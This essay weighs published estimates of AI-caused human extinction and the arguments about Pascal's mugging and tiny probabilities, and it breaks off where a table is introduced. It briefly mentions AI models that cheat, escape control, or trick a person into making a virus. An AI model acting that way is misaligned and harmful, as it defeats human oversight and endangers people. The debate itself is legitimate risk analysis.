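In the autumn of 2026, people who work in AI were announcing their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent.

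These figures cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Hubinger meant the next decade. According to *Will AI kill us all* (2026), Irving gave no date, and Williams meant the next three years, assuming that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. People easily drop such details when they repeat a number. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) applies Hubinger's estimate to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

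### Where a probability can come from

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a number like Hubinger's is right. They write that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and that readers should do the same for p(doom). They think a forecaster could answer in only three ways.

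A forecaster could estimate a probability by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The choice of class might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

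The choice of class also matters far more here than it does for a driver. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which would give humanity about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in any century. But every other human species that once lived alongside ours is extinct, which suggests much worse odds for whichever species is less capable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, says that counting the people AI has killed so far would probably give a very low figure, but that this figure would apply to today's technology and not to the machines people fear.

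The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Nobody has ever recorded an asteroid impact big enough to ruin the world's harvests, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger, so they can extend that pattern to giant ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky for long enough to ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how machines escape control. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, but he had to supply each one by judgment.

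The third way to estimate a probability is by judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who relies on judgment doesn't have to show how she reached her figure, but she is asking people to trust her, so they need to know whether her judgment has been good in the past.

Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in October 2026 with a new introduction, because they thought that talk of p(doom) was influencing politicians more than ever and that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They object only to forecasts of existential catastrophe, which don't come from any method that anyone has shown to work. They think numbers usually improve a forecast, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

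### Why a good record may not help

Forecasters can build a track record on questions about the near future. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel that Narayanan advises, asked people to predict the length of the longest task that any AI system would complete with 80 per cent success on METR's tests by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute's report, gives a median forecast of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which Ramez Naam puts at about four hours. By his figure, AI had already passed all three groups' median forecasts with roughly eight months of the year left.

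We should therefore trust these forecasters a little less about the speed of AI progress, but the result is almost no evidence of how well they can predict what a superintelligence would do. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with the example of a forecaster who is brilliant at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections gives us no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

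Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events by checking forecasts against what happens. Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that he never goes below 1 per cent, even when the truth is one in a million. G would be a terrible guide to the risk of extinction, but on ordinary questions the two would score almost identically. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of F outscoring G under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

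Their figures exaggerate a real difficulty. The figures are based on the assumptions that F and G answer different questions and that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to separate them. If F and G answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. If a judge counted only the events that F rated below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. Someone who says 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million is even easier to catch. If he gives 1 per cent for each of 300 unrelated events and is right, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will happen, so if none does, he is probably exaggerating.

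But a judge needs hundreds of events to do this, and human extinction can happen only once. She would have to test a forecaster on other unlikely events, such as coups and earthquakes. She would then face the same problem as with the election forecaster, because she would have to assume that someone who exaggerates the risk of coups also exaggerates the risk from AI.

### The tournament and the survey

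Narayanan and Kapoor regard the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the best forecasting exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts, superforecasters and others estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds, earning money if they succeeded.

The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter said 12 per cent or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them said 1 per cent or less. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed" by months of argument. In a follow-up study, they found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The participants seem to have started with different priors and seen little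 evidence strong enough to change their minds.

If Narayanan and Kapoor had to trust one group, they would choose the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have beaten specialists in earlier research. But much of that research was about geopolitics, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, skill in one field may not carry over to another.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much larger group. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. It received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports the figures in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

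The main question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because some researchers gave very high figures. AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question and found that 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

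The next table compares these figures with others from 2026. The broadest definition of catastrophe comes from a panel of 272 experts in an MIT study, as reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

| Who | What counts | By when | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
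| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger | Extinction | About 2036 | More than 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | About 2029 | 70% |
| MIT panel | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or vast damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |

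Some of these estimates are compatible. A researcher could give 3 per cent to extinction by 2100 and 10 per cent to extinction or disempowerment at any time. And $100 billion is a low threshold for a catastrophe, since Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. But the different dates can't explain the gap between Hubinger's estimate and that of the median expert in 2022, because anything that happens by 2036 also happens by 2100.

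### How much does the wording matter?

On some subjects, researchers' answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the same 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers weren't working from a consistent picture of the future.

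Answers to the extinction question have been more consistent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods reports that in 2023 researchers answered four versions of it, with a median of 5 per cent on three and 10 per cent on the other. One badly worded question is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though the researchers could still have been wrong on all four versions.

Researchers can also misreport the answers they collect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as though the experts had given a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

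### Who answers?

Nine out of ten of the researchers asked didn't reply to AI Impacts in 2024. If only 30 per cent of them would have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share for all the researchers would be about 32 per cent, instead of the 51 per cent among those who replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar worry that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm.

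The survey could also understate concern if the researchers it missed are more worried than the rest. Portfolio reports that the survey probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less of their research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical than company staff that AI progress could become explosive.

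Survey estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The two surveys differed in other ways, but people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

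Many similar answers may provide very little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The 10% figure is close to what human researchers say, but the models learned from many of the same texts, quite possibly including news reports about the surveys of those researchers. Asking another 241 models would therefore add hardly any evidence. Human experts share sources too, though they can at least look for new ones.

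### What does disagreement show?

A quarter of researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. The writer Richard Hanania concludes that "the field can't agree on anything" and that an outsider can't do much with such numbers.

Suppose ten doctors look at your X-ray and put your chance of having cancer anywhere from 1 to 90 per cent. Their disagreement suggests that the X-ray is inconclusive and that you shouldn't rely on any one of them, but you would still need another test because it doesn't show that you are healthy. If ten astrologers disagreed in the same way, you could ignore their estimates. Disagreement alone can't show whether AI researchers are more like the doctors or the astrologers. On extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor place them closer to the astrologers, since they say that forecasters' hunches are no more credible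 than anyone else's.

Disagreement among experts does not show that the truth lies in the middle, because one group may simply be right. The middle also depends on the method of averaging. If half the experts say 0.1 per cent and half say 20 per cent, the ordinary average is about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for very unequal estimates, is 1.4 per cent.

Some of the disagreement may be about what people will do. As a reader of Hanania pointed out, an optimistic forecaster may expect governments to ban or severely restrict dangerous AI. If so, her estimate is low partly because of those restrictions, and it would be a mistake to use it as an argument against them.

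A forecaster could avoid this by estimating the risk if nobody takes precautions. That is simple for asteroids, because the estimate can leave out human action altogether. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that it is possible for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. Safety work isn't clearly separate from ordinary product development, so two people may mean different things by "no precautions". The best that forecasters can do is state their assumptions, as Williams did.

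### Does not knowing make us safe?

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where a technology as important as AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He called extinction a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and thought we should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy" of concluding that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

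Alexander is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Not knowing what is in an unlabelled bottle is no reason to drink it. But he also argued that someone with no idea whether a statement is true should give it a 50 per cent chance, so anyone who gives a lower figure must have a reason other than ignorance. This rule fails when there are more than two possibilities. AI could kill everyone, make everyone rich, or change rather little, and those can't all have a 50 per cent chance. Total ignorance doesn't justify any particular number.

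Cowen may have meant only that one frightening future shouldn't outweigh all the others. That is a better argument, but it requires him to say something about how likely the others are. A reader of Alexander's post complained about "null hypothesis football", which is much the same as Dennett's burden tennis.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in its simple form. They say that even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high and that "we just can't know for sure". But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and as one of their readers objected, uncertainty ought to weaken that claim too. They examine reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as living among people who share their fears, but mostly leave aside reasons others might underestimate it, because they think people who want governments to restrict freedom have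 to justify their figures. That is a rule about the burden of proof in politics, and someone who used it to decide what to believe would underestimate the risk.

### Does every decision imply a probability?

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about how likely things are. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write of policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and calling a risk negligible is a way of estimating its probability without giving a number.

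Vague words can hide a lot of disagreement. In Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. Some readers will take that to mean 2 per cent and others 40. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls reducing the danger a global priority but gives no figure. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but prefer its bluntness to false precision. They also observe that people misunderstand numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve "optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower, so they seem to have some idea of what a reasonable number would be.

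Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, including one of Hickman's own. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of AI enabling a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 per cent. If the attack happens, Hickman suggests, the sceptic might raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. That would be inconsistent, because an event she gave a 1 per cent chance can make another at most 100 times as likely, which would raise her estimate only to one in 10,000. Nobody could have noticed the mistake if the sceptic had just said she was "not very worried" before the attack and "more worried" after it.

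Hickman's best example of a useful forecast is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, commentators' predictions ranged from "probably won't" to "distinct possibility". The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this example, because they already agree that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from many past invasions and troop movements.

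The more general reply to them is that people can't avoid acting on a probability. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. A government that understands this and still turns the precaution down is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never discussed a number.

That is true, but the decision shows only whether the government's implied estimate is above or below 1 per cent, and even this assumes that the government considered nothing but costs and probabilities. It might have rejected a precaution because it was unfair, or because it didn't trust the officials who would run it. Having to act on an estimate also doesn't make the estimate accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree that every decision implies a probability and still insist that nobody should treat the implied figure as knowledge.

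### Can we use a range instead?

Someone who can't defend a single figure may be able to defend a range, such as 0.1 to 10 per cent. She then has doubts only about precautions that become worth taking at some level of risk within that range. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and a worried colleague who put it at 10 per cent would disagree about the same precautions. More evidence would help decide which of them to take.

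Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they recommend policies that suit many different estimates of the risk. Hickman reasonably asks which estimates they mean. They could ask her the same question, because the ends of a range are also a matter of judgment. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the tournament's chart, while Williams says 70 per cent. A range that included all of these estimates would rule out almost nothing.

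A range also leaves out how likely each part of it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.1 or 10 per cent. Her middle figure is 0.1 per cent, but her average is about 3.4 per cent, and the average is the right figure to use for a single decision. Nearly all of it comes from the highest figure, so if she has exaggerated that figure, her average is wrong too. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, but warns that averages can mislead. He prefers to show the whole spread of possible risks, which lets readers see how much of the danger depends on a few pessimistic assumptions. More than half of that spread lies below 3 per cent.

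### Should we listen to the people who build it?

The people who build AI know things that outsiders don't, such as how often a new model cheats and whether last month's correction worked. Their fear is therefore some evidence of danger, even if the probabilities they give are guesses. Similarly, you would take seriously a plumber's warning that your boiler might explode, because he knows about boilers, even if he had no statistics on similar ones.

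Talking Points Memo mocks the numbers, comparing them to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory, with one person under 10 per cent, another over 10 and a bold one over 50. But it still takes the warnings seriously, because the companies are quickly building systems that often do things nobody intended. This seems sensible. If a frightened plumber says a boiler has a 37 per cent chance of exploding, you can doubt the figure and still have good reason to turn the boiler off.

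One objection is that the experts who give these probabilities may have an interest in making the technology seem powerful. Philip Ball, who wrote the Prospect essay on Coxon's resignation, argues that the AI industry has spent years presenting its staff as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. People who predict doom advertise the technology's power just as people who promise wonders do. The Canadian critic Paris Marx also doubts that the industry is the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading.

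To judge how much a person's interest matters, we can ask whether they would have said the same thing without believing it. A company chief who calls his product terrifyingly powerful might be trying to impress investors. That explanation works less well for Coxon, who left before his shares vested, or for Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak more freely. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. In one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

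The interviews also illustrate self-selection. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made them, found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Palisade admits that members of safety teams are over-represented, and many people join safety teams because they are already worried. But selection can also work in the opposite direction, because someone who thinks that building AI will kill everyone is less likely to apply for a job building it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that absurdly high, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk.

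The objection about narrow expertise is stronger. Emily Bender says we need many kinds of expertise, and Ball complains that journalists treat insiders with awe and their critics as token sceptics. People can know how to train a language model without knowing how to spread a plague. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares building a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he says that the temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right, and that the whole thing collapses if one piece is out of place.

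Xing's view should count for more than Hubinger's on how hard it is to make a virus, and for less on whether Anthropic can control its next model. Xing's view doesn't settle what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence would by definition be a better microbiologist than Xing, but the machine would still need a laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that the machine could trick a person into making the virus. That might get it a laboratory, but the person would face the same difficulties with temperature and order.

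The same tests should apply to sceptics in the industry. Jensen Huang, who called the fears "made up", sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so he would have good reason to play down the danger whether or not he believed in it. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies. The founders of Mechanize want to automate work, and their company sponsored the post in which Hanania wrote that experts can't agree. People who think AI is safe are also more likely to found an AI company. Designing chips or picking investments doesn't prepare someone to predict a superintelligence's aims any better than training language models does, and probably prepares them worse.

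Narayanan and Kapoor don't run an AI company, but they publish under the name AI as Normal Technology, so their reputations would suffer if AI turned out not to be normal. That stake matters when they ask readers to trust their judgment, for example that restricting AI would make catastrophe more likely. Readers can check their argument about reference classes for themselves, so the stake is irrelevant there.

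## Should a tiny chance of an enormous loss decide what we do?

People who distrust every estimate of p(doom) often hear that the exact figure hardly matters, because extinction would be so terrible that we should try to prevent it even if the chance is tiny. Critics answer that anyone could justify almost anything this way by imagining a big enough disaster. Both sides are arguing about expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

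Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach only one of two wrecks before dark. One person is certainly clinging to the nearer wreck. There is a 20 per cent chance that ten people are clinging to the farther one, and an 80 per cent chance that nobody is. Going to the nearer wreck saves one person, while going to the farther one saves 0.2 × 10 = 2 people on average. Over many such cases, a lifeboat service that always chose the higher expected value would save about twice as many people as one that always chose the certain rescue.

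Now suppose the farther wreck is a ship with 10 million people aboard, but there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it exists. The expected value of going there is 10 lives, so the formula favours it even more strongly. Yet the crew would almost certainly find empty sea while the person on the nearer wreck drowned. With 100 trillion people and a one-in-a-trillion chance, the expected value rises to 100 lives. However small the probability, a large enough number of lives can keep the expected value high.

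### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, and if not, they lose little. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager favours belief however unlikely God is. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Belief and atheism then both offer a chance of an infinite reward, so the argument no longer recommends any particular faith.

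Yudkowsky (2007) gave that example in *Pascal's Mugging* to show that the problem doesn't require infinite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

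A very low prior, the obvious answer to such a wild story, may still be too high. The standard mathematical ways of setting a prior penalise a claim for being complicated to describe, and some enormous numbers are very easy to describe. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give an unimaginably large number.

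Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the five dollars. He worried that an AI built to maximise expected value might sacrifice the Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep a promise, and Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the money. Pascal finds this much less likely, because the wallet contains 10 livres and he doubts that the mugger has 20,000.

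So the mugger stops offering money. He says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. As evidence he mentions his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion.

Pascal values the money in his wallet as much as one happy day, and he values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of receiving them has an expected value of 100 happy days, which is 100 times what the wallet is worth to him. Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

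Almost everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but it is surprisingly hard to say what it was.

### Ignoring very small chances

Perhaps he should have treated such a small probability as zero. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) trace this idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently.

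Smith argues that people with limited time can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, Smith concludes that we may also ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Monton points out that maximising expected value gives good results on average over a very long run of choices, but each of us has one fairly short life, and Pascal would die long before he was likely to win a one in 10 quadrillion gamble.

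Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) replies that Smith's own rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below the threshold, we may also ignore anything below twice the threshold, then three times, and eventually everything. Wilkinson finds Monton's argument reasonable for someone gambling only with her own life. But how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and if enough of them take good long shots, some will succeed.

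A threshold also makes the answer depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in a million. In a raffle with 10 million tickets, every ticket's chance of winning is below the threshold, but somebody will still win. If a reactor could melt down in 10,000 different ways, each with a chance of one in 2 million, an engineer who ignored each of them would overlook a total risk of 0.5 per cent.

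Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and discounting only the extreme ends almost to zero. The engineer would then have to count all the meltdowns together. But with any threshold, a chance just below it of creating a vast number of happy lives (a 1 followed by 80 zeros) would be no better than a chance just above it of creating a single happy life.

### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

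Pascal could also have refused to hand over his wallet if he had thought there was a limit to how good a life could be. If a billion happy days were already close to that limit, 1,000 quadrillion would be hardly any better, so a tiny chance of them would be worth almost nothing. Economists often make this assumption, which they call bounded utility.

Beckstead and Thomas test the idea that value has an upper limit with a coin toss. On heads you get 10 billion years of happy life, and on tails an hour of misery. Someone offers to raise the prize for heads to a number of years with 80 zeros if you accept one extra second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit, you should refuse. A limit can also make our choices depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If distant galaxies were full of happy people, the universe might already be near its maximum value,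 and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly improve it.

Limits on how bad an outcome can be are even harder to accept, and they matter more for a debate about catastrophe. Suppose killing 4 billion people counted as 95 per cent as bad as killing 8 billion. Given a choice between losing 4 billion people for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion, a government should then take the gamble, even though it would kill 7.2 billion on average.

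### Distrusting enormous claims

Before the mugger in Bostrom's story brought up magic, Pascal had a good answer: the more money someone promises, the less we should believe him. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this. A promise of 1,000 happy days would be worth 0.001 days to Pascal if he gave it a one in a million chance of being kept. A promise of a million days would be worth less, only 0.0001 days, if he gave it a one in 10 billion chance.

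Wikipedia's article on *Pascal's mugging* quotes a comment the economist Robin Hanson made on Yudkowsky's post, suggesting why the probability should fall that fast. Very few people can ever control the fate of an enormous population. If a trillion people exist, the chance that you are the one who decides what happens to all of them should start at around one in a trillion, which cancels out the size of the stakes.

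Yudkowsky objected that this goes too far, because we should start taking the mugger seriously if he snapped his fingers and opened a hole in the sky. But with a number like 3^^^^3, the penalty is so large that nothing a human could see would be strong enough evidence to overcome it.

Holden Karnofsky made a more practical argument in 2011, when he was running GiveWell, an organisation that looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, he argued that people should combine any estimate with what they already know about similar cases, and that a rougher estimate should change their minds less.

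Suppose a typical good charity saves one life for a given sum, and most are within about one life of that figure. A charity with careful evidence claims to save three lives, give or take one. Another claims to save 100, but its figure comes from a series of guesses and could easily be out by 100. If the differences between charities and the errors in the estimates both follow bell curves, the best estimate of how many lives a charity saves is an average of the typical figure and its claim, each weighted by one divided by the square of its uncertainty.

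For the careful charity, both weights are 1, so the best estimate is two lives, halfway between one and three. For the other charity, the typical figure still has a weight of 1, but the claim has a weight of only 1/10,000.

| Lives the charity claims to save | Likely error | Best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

The charity that claims to save three lives is the best choice. Among the other charities, those that make bigger claims are worse choices, because the uncertainty grows with the size of the claim. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly argues that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an estimate.

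This is the most useful reply to the mugger, because it explains why ordinary people are right to be suspicious of wild claims without telling them to ignore every small chance. But the results depend on the bell curve, under which a charity 100 times better than average is practically impossible. Some projects are that good, such as the campaign to eradicate smallpox, which cost about $300 million and ended a disease that had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. If a few such projects exist, we should discount large claims less.

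The adjustment is also no reason to think superintelligence is safe, because it applies to any rough estimate, including a critic's estimate that the danger is one in a billion.

### The case for taking long shots

Wilkinson thinks these ways out are worse than the problem. He defends what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save a life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, even if its chance of success is one in a number with 100 zeros.

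He admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence wrong one time in a million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

Beckstead and Thomas show how a series of sensible choices can lead to fanaticism. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving you ten years. You accept. He then offers 100 years if you let the chance fall by another 0.1 per cent, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for a number of years with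 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and you die that night.

To avoid this ending, you have to refuse one of the swaps, however large a reward the devil offers for a tiny extra risk, or say that the last ticket was not better than the first even though each was better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas find both positions unpalatable, along with accepting every swap, which they call recklessness. With a few weak assumptions, recklessness leads back to Pascal's wager, because a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

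So every theory of tiny probabilities has some consequence that is hard to believe. But most decisions don't depend on which theory is right. For example, neither Smith nor Wilkinson would tell you to ignore a 5 per cent chance of being killed.

### Is the warning about AI a mugging?

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* criticises the term's occasional use for anything with high stakes, whatever the probability. The median estimate of 10 per cent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey is a quadrillion times the chance that Pascal gives the mugger. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is nearly 4,000 times higher than a threshold of one in a million. Huw Price also answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging by pointing to the size of the probability. Yudkowsky agrees that people who worry about existential risk shouldn't argue from low probabilities of large impacts.

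A sceptic can object that this reply assumes the number in dispute. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about such estimates, the researchers' percentages may be no better evidence than the mugger's pale face. But an unreliable estimate isn't necessarily too high, so the sceptic still needs her own reasons for a very low figure, such as evidence that engineers will keep control.

A sceptic has a better objection if she asks what the person being warned can do about the risk. If an asteroid were certain to hit the Earth next week and nobody could deflect it, the expected value of donating to asteroid defence would be zero. A government might be able to reduce the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 9. A student who agrees with the government about the risk and gives $100 to a research group might reduce it by one in a trillion. Only the student is being asked to act on a tiny chance of an enormous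 benefit.

The forum's entry compares this kind of work to voting. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote then has an expected value of $3,000, which is excellent for an hour's work. Hardly anyone calls voting a Pascal's mugging. Similarly, if a million donors together reduced the risk by 1 percentage point, each would reduce it by one in 100 million on average. If they all followed a rule of ignoring effects that small, they would lose the whole benefit. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that the case for giving priority to the far future holds even if people discount small probabilities.

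Voters know which candidate their vote will help, but people who try to make AI safer may not know whether they are helping. A researcher who joins a company's safety team might prevent a disaster, or might make the company's products easier to sell and so speed up the race. If an action is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is zero however high the stakes are, for the same reason that Professor God undermines Pascal's wager.

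In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. He argues from plausible facts about how long humanity might last and from the minute chance that an everyday action could affect its future. Even if the risk of extinction is quite large, his argument is a bad reason to buy him a drink, because there is no good reason to think a pint would reduce that risk.

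### People alive now and people not yet born

Whether such tiny effects can matter depends heavily on whether we count future people. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lived for a century, there would be 10 quadrillion future lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

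The table compares that future with the roughly 8 billion people alive now.

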